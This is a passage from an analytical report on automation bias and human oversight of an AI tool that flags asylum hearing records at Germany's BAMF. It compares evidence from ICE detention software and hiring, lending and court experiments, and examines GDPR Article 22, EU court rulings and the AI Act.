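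The British pilots involved asylum officials but did not test whether they relied on the tools too much. For the country-information tool APS, the UK government compared 270 cases that decision-makers handled with the tool and 214 that others handled without it. The pilot did not include deliberately wrong output, so it cannot show how much of it decision-makers would have followed. Studies of employment offices, child protection services and criminal courts examine settings less like an asylum hearing. Experiments in which participants choose job applicants or borrowers resemble a hearing least. They isolate the effect of machine advice best, but nobody's safety depends on the participants' choices.

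### Detention recommendations in the United States

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and detains migrants, has used a "risk classification assessment" since the early 2010s. The software rates how dangerous a person is and how likely they are to abscond, and then an ICE officer decides. Until 2017 the software could recommend detention, recommend release or refer the case to a supervisor. ICE then changed it to never recommend release.

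*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* uses this sudden change as a natural experiment. Releases fell from about 10 per cent of all decisions to about 5 per cent. If the recommendations had only matched what officers would have done anyway, removing the recommendation to release should have made little difference. Some officers evidently released people because the software recommended it.

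Only about 5% of decisions changed, but they made up half of all releases. Security reports are also rare at BAMF, so flags that changed an officer's mind in only a few percent of cases could still change a large share of the reports.

The software change may also have worked as an instruction, because an officer who no longer saw any release recommendations could conclude that the agency wanted fewer releases. *Risk Assessment as Policy* gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. Before the change, officers overrode well over half of the release recommendations but almost none of the detention recommendations, whereas they would have followed both if they had simply trusted the computer.

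In one American study of criminal cases, judges overrode 12 per cent of release recommendations and more than half of detention recommendations. The article suggests that ICE officers, unlike judges, may lack the independence to release someone against the software's advice. They work for the agency that carries out the detention, while a judge can ignore what the police would prefer.

BAMF's case officers are also employees who follow internal instructions. If their superiors blame them more for missing a threat than for filing an unnecessary report, the American pattern suggests that they will readily confirm doubtful flags. Blame also seems to influence caseworkers in employment services. Research found that they put more effort into clients for whom software predicted a short period of unemployment, apparently because a longer one would look like their own failure.

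### Why officials rarely override the software

The share of recommendations that ICE officers overrode varied widely over the years. The table combines the article's findings with figures from Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention*, The Intercept (2020) and the homeland security news site HSToday, which reported the results of a government inspection.

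| Period | Recommendations | Overridden by officers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year of use | All | Nearly 22% | Vice |
| After changes to the software in 2014 | All | 7.6% | Vice |
| Before the 2017 change | Release | Well over half | *Risk Assessment as Policy* |
| Before the 2017 change | Detention | Almost none | *Risk Assessment as Policy* |
| 2017 to early 2020, New York office | All | Under 1% | The Intercept |
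| Fiscal years 2022 and 2023 | Detention | 3% | HSToday |

The override rate fell from 22 to 7.6 per cent after a change to the software. Officers probably overrode fewer recommendations because they agreed with more of them. That is harmless if the officers were right, but if they were too quick to detain people, the new software may only have copied their mistake.

The figure for New York has two competing explanations. A lawsuit reported by The Intercept called the software a rubber stamp, which implies that officers detained people because the computer recommended it. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention* argues instead that officers manipulated the tool to detain low-risk immigrants across the board, in line with the Trump administration's policy of releasing nobody. Officers following such a policy would agree with software that never recommends release, even if they did not trust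 it.

*The Human Factor* also found that ICE staff, mainly supervisors, rejected the software's risk recommendations at rates that varied with the electoral cycle. ICE used only two versions of the software in the years the study compared, 2012 and 2016, so changes to the program cannot easily explain the pattern. Supervisors may have judged similar cases differently when the political pressure on them changed.

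Lack of time can produce the same low rate. An officer with 15 flagged records and three free hours has twelve minutes for each. If a full reading takes half an hour, she has to decide from the marked lines and what she remembers of the hearing. She may confirm nearly every flag even if she thinks the software is poor.

From 2014, Polish employment offices used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could receive. Clerks could change the result but rarely did, and it is unclear whether they trusted the software, agreed with it or had no time to question it. Clerks can also influence the result beforehand through how they enter a client's answers, and a correction made this way would not count as an override.

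Dutch authorities have used an automated system since 2015 to assess risk in visa applications. It classifies some applicants as high-risk because of their age and nationality, and these applicants find it hard to get a visa. Critics inside the administration warned that the procedure might discriminate on ethnic grounds, and courts have overturned decisions in several cases. A high-risk rating may make officials suspicious of an application before they read it. But a high refusal rate does not prove this, because officials may also examine these applications more closely and find real problems that they overlook in others. To distinguish bias from closer scrutiny, the authorities would have to give officials similar applications with different risk ratings.

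### Experiments with hiring, lending and teaching

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues made a comparison of this kind for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and decide how much borrowed money to pay back. They used the results to train two kinds of program to predict who would do well. The "fair" program ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" one used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

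In 2023, 1,411 personnel and banking professionals then chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these people, and earned more if the person they chose did well. 460 professionals decided alone, 474 saw the fair program's grades and 477 saw the generic program's grades. The researchers told the 477 that relying on the generic program might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the two programs equally often, but not very closely. Even when a program graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose the higher-graded one only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject useful machine advice, rather than automation bias.

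The biased advice still changed the outcome. Professionals who decided alone favoured women, although 51 per cent of all participants had said they preferred men. Those who used the generic program discriminated against women and Italians. With the fair program, the gender difference disappeared but the nationality bias remained.

Advice that people often ignore can still shift overall outcomes because its errors all point the same way. If professionals choose the woman in 52 of 100 mixed pairs without advice, a program that always favours the man can lower that to 47 by changing five choices. The professionals' own mistakes partly cancel out because some favour men and others women, but the program pushes them all towards the man. At BAMF, a badly chosen key term could likewise produce wrong flags about one country in every branch office, and these could skew decisions even if most officers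 dismissed most of them.

The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the experiment that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. The experiment supports this conclusion for choices between two applicants based on a few listed characteristics, but it is weaker evidence about an official who has spent hours with an applicant and can check each flag against the record.

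HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports on a University of Washington experiment in which people followed biased advice more closely than in the European study. Participants chose three of five job candidates to interview, first without advice and then with simulated AI suggestions that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, and their names or memberships signalled their race. Participants therefore had no good reason to prefer one qualified candidate to another, which may be why the suggestions had more influence. A flag may likewise matter most when the officer is unsure whether a passage is reportable.

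In their first two experiments, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found that people did not follow an algorithm more readily than a human expert. The 1,509 participants made decisions about the employment of school teachers in the Netherlands. They received a prediction of each teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that conflicted with other evidence. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether it came from the expert or the algorithm.

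This is selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits what one already believes. A third experiment, with Dutch civil servants, did not find it. The researchers ran that experiment shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm to investigate childcare benefits, and they suggested that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. This seems plausible, but they could not test it, and it is unclear how long such an effect would last.

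### How a flag could mislead an officer

These studies support three explanations of how machine output influences people, though to different degrees. One is anchoring, the tendency to start from a suggested answer and adjust too little. Gaudeul and colleagues found that a better grade made professionals more likely to choose an applicant, even after controlling for the applicant's characteristics. The professionals could see those characteristics, so the grade had an influence of its own. It may have worked as an anchor, or the professionals may have believed that the program could weigh the characteristics better than they could.

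At BAMF, the officer sees from the colour that a passage may be reportable before she reads it. She may then look for reasons to agree. When she reads the sentence about the young man who stood at the checkpoint with a rifle, she might ask whether anything rules out a report, whereas without the colour she would have asked whether anything called for one. In a doubtful case, the two questions can lead to different answers.

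According to *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), numerous studies show that people, including experts, also examine a case less independently when an automated system helps them. The article cites a 1999 study by Skitka and colleagues in which participants monitored instruments in a simulated flight. When an automated aid failed to alert participants to an event, they were more likely to miss it than participants who had no aid.

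An officer may likewise miss the neighbour in the pharmacist's record if the software does not mark him. But a hearing record, unlike a pilot's instruments, does not change, so the officer can reread it. It also contains a connected story, so the shots at the checkpoint may make her wonder who gave the orders. Judging by the experiment, omission errors are likely at BAMF, but their frequency cannot be predicted from it.

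Selective adherence would distribute errors unevenly among applicants. For example, the software might flag similar statements by a young man who carried supplies for a militia and an elderly woman who cooked for it. An officer who thinks of young men as fighters may confirm the first flag and dismiss the second. Both decisions would look like independent judgement, and the officer's override rate of 50 per cent would not worry a supervisor.

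Gaudeul and colleagues' findings limit this explanation. Professionals who preferred men or Germans chose them more often, but their preferences had no more influence with either program than without one, so neither program seemed to give them an excuse to act on their prejudices more freely. The same may be true of BAMF officers, in which case removing the software would not remove the unequal treatment.

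### Distrust of machine advice

People can also dismiss correct advice. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites an experiment in which people overrode even highly reliable predictions. It also notes that reliance depends on how accurate a system seems and on what people have heard about its accuracy. BAMF has no error rate to give its officers, so they have to judge the flags from their own experience.

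Officials may also judge flags by their experience with other software. BAMF, for example, has a name-analysis program that estimates where an applicant's Arabic name is common. In the first half of 2023, according to the Bundesregierung, 24 per cent of its reports supported what applicants said about their origin and 27 per cent did not. The other 49 per cent contained no usable clue or one that staff could not verify. An officer who has learned to pay little attention to these reports may treat flags the same way, even though they come from a different program with a different task.

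In laboratory experiments, people usually keep to their own judgment when an algorithm advises them. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on algorithms in the courts, reports a study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which laypeople predicted whether defendants would reoffend. They changed 7 per cent of their predictions after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another experiment, by Green and Chen, people with advice predicted more accurately than people without it but less accurately than the algorithm alone, so they would have done better to follow it more often.

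Real judges also vary in how they respond to algorithms. *Man and machine* reports that judges in a trial of one American tool followed its recommendations 70 per cent of the time, while other studies found that judges often override such tools. Some judges outperform the algorithm, but others may make its results worse, since Stevenson and Doleac found that a defendant's race, age, marital status and employment all helped to predict when judges departed from its recommendations.

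Researchers disagree about whether people can tell good advice from bad. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* argues from several experiments that they usually cannot, and that they reject accurate advice, rely on inaccurate advice and add inconsistencies of their own. If that is true of BAMF officers, they will confirm many wrong flags and dismiss many correct ones, and requiring a second signature will correct few of these errors.

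*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found better judgement in practice among staff at an American child protection service who decided which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. Because of a technical fault, the software sometimes showed them a wrong risk score. They were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They did not know about the fault, so they must have noticed that something in the case did not fit.

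Unlike most participants in experiments, the child protection staff had experience of the work and information about each family beyond the score. A BAMF officer who conducted the hearing is in a similar position and may realise at once that a flag is based on a misunderstanding of the applicant. A colleague who takes over the file, or an employee of the central security unit, knows only what the record contains. The American result is therefore most encouraging where the officer who heard the applicant also rates the flags.

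### Training at BAMF

BAMF relies on training and a second check to keep officials from blindly trusting flags. The government has not published what the training covers or any test of whether it works, so the evidence has to come from other sources.

In an experiment on selecting job applicants with AI support, some participants received only general information, some were told that the system could make mistakes and some were reminded that they were responsible for the decision. Those told about possible mistakes said they checked the recommendations more thoroughly, but those reminded of their responsibility did not. This is relevant because the German government also stresses that its officers are responsible for each report. However, the participants were describing their own behaviour, and people who have just heard a warning may think they check more carefully than they do.

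In the University of Washington experiment, bias fell by 13 per cent when participants first took a test of their unconscious associations. This is a useful effect for a short exercise, but most of the bias remained. The experiment also measured choices soon after the test, whereas BAMF's officers have to judge flags months after a training course, when its effect may have faded.

Participants in Gaudeul and colleagues' European experiment knew from a warning that the generic program took gender and nationality into account, but the program still changed their choices. Thirteen of them later took part in interviews and workshops, where they asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation and complained that they never learned whether their own decisions or the program's advice had been right.

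Training at BAMF would probably help more if officers saw examples of typical mistakes and found out how they had done. An instructor could show them the flag on the kitchen explosion and a record where the software missed a militia's local nickname. The officers would rate such records, hear which of their decisions were wrong, and repeat the exercise with new records some months later so that BAMF could see whether they had improved. At present a case officer may hear back when the central security unit rejects a proposal, but nobody can tell her about a fact that everyone overlooked.

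### The second check

A second reader can stop some wrong reports, but the check loses most of its value if she mainly trusts the first reader. In a hypothetical example, case officers confirm 30 per cent of wrong flags. If the central security unit judges independently and also lets through 30 per cent of what it receives, 9 per cent of the wrong flags end up in reports. If its staff assume that the officer had good reasons and let through 80 per cent, 24 per cent do.

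The American experience shows that a second level of review does not guarantee care. ICE supervisors can override the software, and anyone who departs from its recommendation has to explain why. From October 2021 to September 2023, ICE released 11,754 people whom the software had recommended detaining. HSToday reports that inspectors examined a sample of 266 of these cases and found that officers and supervisors had not sufficiently justified the release in 190, or 71 per cent. The inspectors blamed a lack of oversight. Without a sufficient explanation, a later reader cannot tell whether a release was right or wrong.

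No second reader can find a fact that nobody shows her. Let *r* be the share of reportable facts that the software flags, *a* the share of these flags that the case officer confirms, and *u* the share of unflagged facts that she finds herself. If the central security unit approves a share *s* of the correct proposals, then

share of reportable facts that BAMF reports = *s* × [*ra* + (1 − *r*)*u*]

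The unit controls only *s*, which cannot be more than 1. If the software flags 70 of 100 reportable facts, and the officer confirms 63 of them and finds 9 more, the unit receives 72. The other 28 remain in the file even if the unit's staff make no mistakes, and each correct proposal they reject adds to the missed facts. The second check can therefore reduce the number of wrong reports but not the number of missed facts.

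BAMF could change this by assigning the unit blind second readings. The unit's staff could then also tell case officers what kinds of facts they tend to overlook.

### Reading the record before seeing the flags

Case officers would form a more independent view if they marked reportable passages themselves before the page showed any colours. In the experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants changed 7 per cent of their predictions, which suggests that people who have already settled on an answer seldom change it to match a machine's. The drawback is that they may also keep their own mistakes when the machine is right.

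That disadvantage matters less with flags than with a prediction about a defendant. A judge has to choose between two answers, but a case officer can keep her own marks and add the software's. If she finds 60 of 100 reportable facts alone and the software then flags 28 of the other 40, she might confirm 25 of these and reach 85. In the previous example, where she saw the flags first and searched the rest of the record less carefully, she reached 72. These numbers are illustrative, and she will gain less if the software tends to miss the same facts as she does. Nobody has tested having officers mark hearing records before they see the flags.

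BAMF already withholds one kind of machine output until someone decides it is necessary. After its software analyses an applicant's phone, a case officer has to request the report, and a fully qualified lawyer decides whether the officer may use it. According to the German government, the software produced 6,486 such reports in 2022. The rule is meant to protect applicants' privacy, not to prevent bias, but it shows that BAMF can make access to machine output a separate decision in its procedure.

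The government introduced the flags partly so that officers could meet their reporting duties faster, and reading the full record first would use up much of the time saved. BAMF could limit the rule to officers who did not conduct the hearing, because they have no impression of their own to compare with the flags. It could also apply the rule to a random selection of records, which would take less time and still show whether the colours change officers' judgement.

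### Giving reasons for flags and ratings

A flag could come with a reason, such as the key term or reporting criterion behind it, which would help an officer see that the software had mistaken a train for a platoon. In Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment, every participant who received advice saw such reasons. The page showed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade, so a professional could see that a woman had lost points because of her gender. Despite these explanations, the generic program turned the group's preference for women into a preference for men.

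The experiment had no group that received grades without reasons, so the reasons may have prevented even stronger discrimination, though they did not prevent all of it. Reasons would not help with passages the AI missed, because only flagged passages come with reasons.

Officers could also give reasons of their own. Officials who have to explain only rejections have an incentive to accept recommendations, as with the British enforcement tool IPIC. ICE also requires officers to explain only departures from the software, but the effect of this rule is less clear. Before 2017, officers overrode well over half of the release recommendations despite having to explain each override. The extra work therefore cannot be the only reason they almost never overrode a recommendation to detain someone. They may have found it easy to justify detention and risky to justify release.

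None of these studies compares requiring reasons only for rejections with requiring them for every decision. If every decision needs a reason, an officer in a hurry might copy the same sentence into every field. The inspection of ICE suggests this is a real danger if nobody reads the explanations. BAMF could ask for something harder to copy, such as the sentence outside the flag that best supports or contradicts it. The officer would then have to read beyond the flagged lines, whether she confirms the flag or dismisses it.

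### Limiting the caseload

Officers need time to apply rules of this kind. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites studies in which complex tasks and time pressure increased people's reliance on decision aids. Reading a long hearing record for possible crimes, intelligence interests and exceptions is complex, and BAMF's officers also have to decide the asylum claim. A lower caseload should therefore make it easier for them to notice wrong flags and relevant facts that the AI didn't flag.

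No field trial shows how few cases officials would need to have in order to catch the machine's errors. BAMF could find out by giving some teams fewer records for a few months and having other staff reread a sample from every team. If the teams with more time confirmed fewer wrong flags and found more unmarked facts, BAMF could weigh that gain from an extra half-hour per record against the longer wait for other applicants.

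## Legal tests for human involvement

Several rules in European and British law depend on how much a person contributes to a decision, but neither body of law limits how many cases an official may handle when checking machine output. The European rules apply to BAMF, and a separate British test applies to the Home Office.

### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The leading case is the EU Court of Justice's 2023 judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen*, better known as SCHUFA.

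A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score, but not which factors it had used or how it had weighted them. It added that it only sent information to lenders, who made the actual decisions.

The CJEU held that Article 22 applies if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect. The judges interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan if the score was too low. If a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, calculating the score is already the decision, even if a person at the bank signs the refusal.

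The judges wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, a legal commentary, points out that a score's effect depends mainly on how lenders behave. The German court still had to establish whether the score had determined the outcome in OQ's case.

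Article 22 prohibits such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented or a law authorises them. That law must contain safeguards, which according to the CJEU include suitable statistical methods, measures against errors and discrimination, and at least the right to have a person intervene, to state one's view and to contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on sensitive data such as political opinions, religion or ethnic origin, which come up in most asylum hearings.

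### Applying Article 22 to a flag

The German government defends the flags much as SCHUFA defended its scores, by arguing that the software only supplies information and that officers decide. Since the SCHUFA judgment, this argument is no longer sufficient, because it also matters how strongly the officers draw on the flags.

In the earlier example with 6,700 flags, careful officers turned 39 per cent of them into proposals and hurried officers 69 per cent. Neither figure is close to "almost all cases". If BAMF's real figures are similar, a flag does not determine what officers do and is probably not a decision. A court would have reason to look more closely if officers confirmed 98 per cent of their flags.

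Even 98 per cent would not be conclusive, because nearly every flag might be correct. A BAMF officer can check the flagged passage herself, whereas a bank employee who sees a low score cannot recalculate it.

The gap that worried the judges is also smaller here, because BAMF both runs the software and employs the officers, so it can explain both steps. A gap is more likely between BAMF and the police, because the BKA receives a report that two officials have approved and may not know that a program picked out the passage.

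The report itself might also be a decision with a significant effect, depending on whom it concerns. After a report about the checkpoint, the police may ask the pharmacist to testify, or she may never learn of the report. The same report could start a criminal investigation into the former neighbour in Hamburg. Article 22 also protects him because BAMF processes his data, even though he was not at the hearing and has probably never heard of the software.

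The government could argue that a report changes nobody's legal position, because the police still have to examine it and need their own legal grounds for any further step. But information can stay in police or intelligence files for years and affect how officials treat a person later. Under the European data protection authorities' guidelines on automated decisions, a long-lasting impact is one sign of a significant effect. A court would probably find such an effect more readily if the report describes someone as a suspect rather than a witness.

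A claimant would find it harder to prove that the report rests solely on automated processing, because two officials must approve it. Under the same guidelines, human involvement counts if the person has the authority and competence to change the result and considers all the relevant data. BAMF's officers have the authority, but whether they consider all the relevant data depends on how much of the record they read.

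On the public evidence, Article 22 probably does not prohibit the flags. It would apply if officers and the central security unit approved the flags as a matter of routine, and the laws the government cited in 2023 would then be a weak defence. Those laws oblige BAMF to investigate claims and pass on information, but the government did not point to any provision in them that authorises automated decisions or contains the necessary safeguards. BAMF must also be able to show that it complies with the GDPR's basic principles, including the accuracy of personal data, and without an error rate it has little evidence of accuracy.

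Part of the reporting may lie outside the GDPR. The regulation does not cover activities outside the scope of EU law, such as national security, and the government could argue that information for the intelligence services falls under this exemption. The argument is weaker for the BKA, which deals with crime and received more than half of the transmissions in 2025. When the police process the information, a separate EU directive applies, with a similar ban on purely automated decisions. Article 22 may also change, because the European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR. These were still under negotiation according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an overview by the law firm White & Case.

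### Human review of air passenger data

In a case about air travel, the EU Court of Justice described in more detail what a human check must involve. Under an EU directive on passenger name records (PNR), the booking data that airlines hold, each member state runs a unit that automatically compares passengers with databases of wanted people and with criteria the unit has set in advance. A member of staff must review each match individually before the unit passes it to the police or another authority.

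In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the CJEU upheld the passenger name record (PNR) directive but interpreted it strictly. The case began when a Belgian human rights organisation challenged Belgium's PNR law. PNR screening closely resembles BAMF's procedure, in which software searches everyone's records and a person checks the result before a security authority receives it. The court was concerned about errors. In 2018 and 2019, human review had shown at least five out of six PNR matches to be wrong.

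The table compares their main requirements for the review with what the German government has disclosed about BAMF.

| Requirement for passenger data | Position at BAMF |
|---|---|
| A person reviews every match before the police receive it | A case officer and the central security unit both do |
| Reviewers have clear and objective criteria | An internal instruction exists, but the criteria are not public |
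| Reviewers look for false matches and discriminatory results | Officers can reject wrong flags, but BAMF keeps no figures on reports by country of origin |
| The unit passes on a match only if there is a reasonable suspicion against the person | BAMF also reports victims and witnesses |
| The unit documents the automated search and the human review | Officers enter ratings, but the government mentions no written reasons |
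| The result of the human review takes precedence | Nothing leaves BAMF because of a flag alone |

At BAMF, two people check each report, which is more than the judges required. BAMF may also meet the requirement for clear criteria, because the criteria have to guide the reviewers but need not all be public. Outsiders cannot tell whether its internal instruction is precise.

The PNR rules and BAMF's duty to report differ much more over suspicion. Under the PNR rules, the unit could pass on a match for the neighbour who gave orders at the checkpoint, but not for the pharmacist who saw him there. The directive also limits the use of the data to terrorism and serious crime, and the CJEU treated this list as exhaustive. BAMF's duty covers anything of interest to the intelligence services, so a witness's account of a foreign army's equipment could lead to a report even though it suggests no crime.

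The CJEU also ruled out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weighting without human intervention or review. The judges feared that nobody would be able to explain why such a program had produced a match, which would make the human review pointless and deprive people of an effective remedy. BAMF's dictionaries resemble criteria set in advance, because staff write them. Its language models are harder to classify, because BAMF says the system learns from officers' feedback. But if staff select the new training excerpts and release each new version, the models do not change without human intervention.

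Opacity remains a concern because no official can say exactly why a model gave an excerpt a value of 0.75. It hinders review less at BAMF than it would at an airport. An officer who sees a flag on "checkpoint" can judge the passage without knowing how the model classified it, while an airport reviewer who has only a passenger's route, ticket and seat may not understand what was supposed to be suspicious.

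The judgment does not bind BAMF directly, because it interprets a directive about air travel. The government could also argue that the state searches passengers' data although they have told it nothing, whereas asylum applicants give an account to an official who would have to report certain facts even without software. But the judges derived their requirements from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, particularly the rights to privacy, data protection and non-discrimination. BAMF must respect these rights when it applies European asylum law.

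A court could reasonably expect BAMF to have precise review criteria and records of how staff applied them. It is less likely to require everyone named in a report to be under suspicion, because German law obliges BAMF to pass on more than suspicions. A claimant seeking that requirement would have to challenge the law as well as the software.

### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, does not depend on whether a machine has taken a decision. It imposes duties on AI systems intended for certain sensitive uses, which it calls high-risk and lists in its Annex III. Point 7 of the annex deals with migration, asylum and border control. Two of its entries could cover the flags:

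- systems that assess a risk, including a security risk, posed by a person who wants to enter or has entered a member state
- systems that help authorities examine asylum applications with regard to the applicant's eligibility, including the reliability of evidence

The other two entries cover lie detectors and the identification of people.

The entry on security risks fits the system's old nickname, "Gefährderanalyse", better than it fits the software's actual output. The software marks a passage about a shooting whether the speaker fired or ran away, so it does not assess the danger the speaker poses. A critic could reply that BAMF wants the flags partly to find dangerous people, and that the officer only completes an assessment the software has begun.

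Under the AI Act, a system's classification depends on its intended purpose, which the provider describes in documents such as the instructions for use. The government has made the Act's entry on asylum applications harder to avoid, because in 2023 it cited BAMF's duty to clarify the facts of a claim, including exclusion grounds, as a legal basis for the software. If the flags help officers examine exclusion grounds, they help them examine eligibility. The provision the government cited no longer exists, so BAMF might now describe reporting as the only purpose. But the officer who decides the claim would still see the same colours in the same record.

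The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security. The flagging system is unlikely to qualify for this exemption, because most of its 2025 transmissions with a known recipient went to the criminal police. Annex III has a separate list for law enforcement, but it covers systems used by or on behalf of law enforcement authorities, and BAMF is an asylum authority that runs the software to meet its own duties.

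### The exception for preparatory tasks

A system listed in Annex III is not always high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because they do not materially influence a decision. The exemption applies if a system meets one of four conditions, one of which is that it performs only a preparatory task for an assessment. The preamble gives searching and text processing in file handling as examples, and BAMF's software does both.

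Read literally, this provision exempts any preparatory tool. On a stricter reading, BAMF would also have to show that the flags do not materially influence the outcome. The stricter reading fits the exemption's purpose better, because a preparatory tool can still influence the decision. In the pharmacist's record, the flag may determine which five sentences the officer reads closely and whether she notices the neighbour.

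The European Commission was supposed to clarify such cases in guidelines by early February 2026, within 18 months of the Act's entry into force on 1 August 2024. In July 2026, the *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), a chart by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), still listed these guidelines as forthcoming.

The exception never applies to a system that profiles people. The AI Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects, such as someone's reliability, behaviour, location or movements. A flag on the young man's statement "I stood at the checkpoint until evening" concerns his behaviour and location. But the model only checks whether the excerpt belongs to a reporting category. It does not combine facts about him from across the record or predict what he will do.

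On balance, the flags look more like a search than profiling. That would change if BAMF added up the flags in each record and ranked applicants by the total, even if officers still read every passage. The total would then describe the applicant. The dialect software DIAS is already closer to profiling because it produces an estimate about the applicant.

BAMF puts the system into service under its own responsibility, so it is probably both the provider and the user under the AI Act. It therefore makes the initial classification itself. If it considers a listed system exempt, it must document its reasons and register the system, and the national authorities can ask to see the assessment. In *AI and Asylum in the EU Legal Framework* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025), the legal scholar Agnese Palazzi criticises the fact that asylum systems go into a part of the EU register that the public cannot see.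 Journalists and lawyers may therefore never learn that BAMF considered its software exempt, or why.

The flagging system probably falls under the entry on asylum applications as long as its output is used to examine exclusion grounds. The exception may still remove it from the high-risk category, depending on how much the flags influence officers. BAMF could measure this influence with the blind second readings described earlier.

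### What Article 14 would require

If the system is high-risk, Article 14 of the AI Act obliges its provider to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias, a danger the Act mentions specifically for systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions.

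BAMF's officers can already read the passage behind a flag and dismiss the flag. They would have more difficulty understanding the system's limits. An officer may know that the software makes mistakes, but she cannot know whether it misses three or thirty of every hundred reportable passages. Nobody has told her whether it does worse with summaries than with transcripts, or with some interpreting languages than with others.

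The duty to be aware of automation bias is also weaker than it sounds, because warning participants in the European hiring and lending experiment did not protect them from that bias. BAMF could meet this part of Article 14 with a good training course, and its officers could still confirm wrong flags.

Two other provisions might therefore change more in practice. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and the provider must state the accuracy figures in the instructions for use. BAMF could no longer reply that it records no error rate because officers make the decisions. Article 26 requires the authority using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An officer who has twelve minutes for a record that takes half an hour to read could argue that she lacks the necessary support.

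Article 14 of the AI Act normally requires two people to separately confirm a match made by remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. States can waive this requirement in asylum and migration matters if they consider it disproportionate. Völkerrechtsblog also warns that the Act relaxes human oversight for asylum systems and could let them operate with minimal human intervention, but the waiver covers only this two-person check. It does not apply to the flagging system, which does not identify anyone by their body. BAMF's second check comes from its own procedure, not the AI Act, so BAMF could abolish it without breaching the two-person rule.

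The 2026 amendment also removes one possible excuse for not testing the software for bias. A new Article 4a lets authorities process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or religion, if this is strictly necessary to find and correct discrimination and they cannot use other data, including anonymised data, instead. It also covers systems that are not high-risk. BAMF could use it to check whether the software wrongly flags members of one religious minority more often than others. The article allows such tests but does not require them.

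### Why the duties may not apply until 2030

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. The legislators explained that technical standards and national supervisory authorities were not ready. FPF also gives the December 2027 date, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists migration among the fields concerned.

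A longer period applies to systems already in use on that date. In general, their operators have to comply only if they significantly change the design afterwards. Under the amended Article 111(2), however, providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes. Cuatrecasas describes the general rule but does not mention this deadline.

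BAMF has used the flagging system since 2022, so it has until 2030 to comply unless it makes a significant change to the system on or after 2 December 2027. Adding the name of a new militia to a dictionary would hardly count as significant, but replacing the BERT models with a large language model that reads and summarises the whole record probably would. If BAMF made that replacement in November 2027, it would still have until 2030.

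The system could therefore run for eight years before anyone can demand the accuracy figures and oversight measures under the AI Act. Until then, the data protection rules apply, along with a general duty to support staff in learning about AI. This duty has existed since February 2025 and covers systems that are not high-risk, but the European Parliament and Council weakened it in 2026. Authorities must take measures to develop their staff's knowledge but do not have to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level. BAMF's training would probably satisfy this duty even if nobody tested its effect.

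### Meaningful human involvement in Britain

The EU's AI Act does not apply to the Home Office. Britain kept Article 22 of the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it. A decision now counts as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. The 2025 Act does not otherwise define "meaningful", though ministers can specify by regulation which kinds of cases meet the test.

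The British reform also relaxed the old prohibition, so organisations may generally take significant decisions without meaningful human involvement if they offer safeguards, such as the chance to contest the result. A ban with narrow exceptions remains for decisions that use sensitive data. Asylum claims nearly always involve a person's religion, politics, ethnic origin, health or sexuality, so the Home Office still has good reason to make sure its caseworkers are meaningfully involved.

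The British data protection authority, the ICO, explained what this means in its guidance on AI, written before the 2025 Act. Reviewers must do more than routinely apply a recommendation. They need real influence on the decision and the authority and competence to go against the system, and they should weigh its output together with all other available information. This standard is close to the European guidelines and requires considerably more than a signature.

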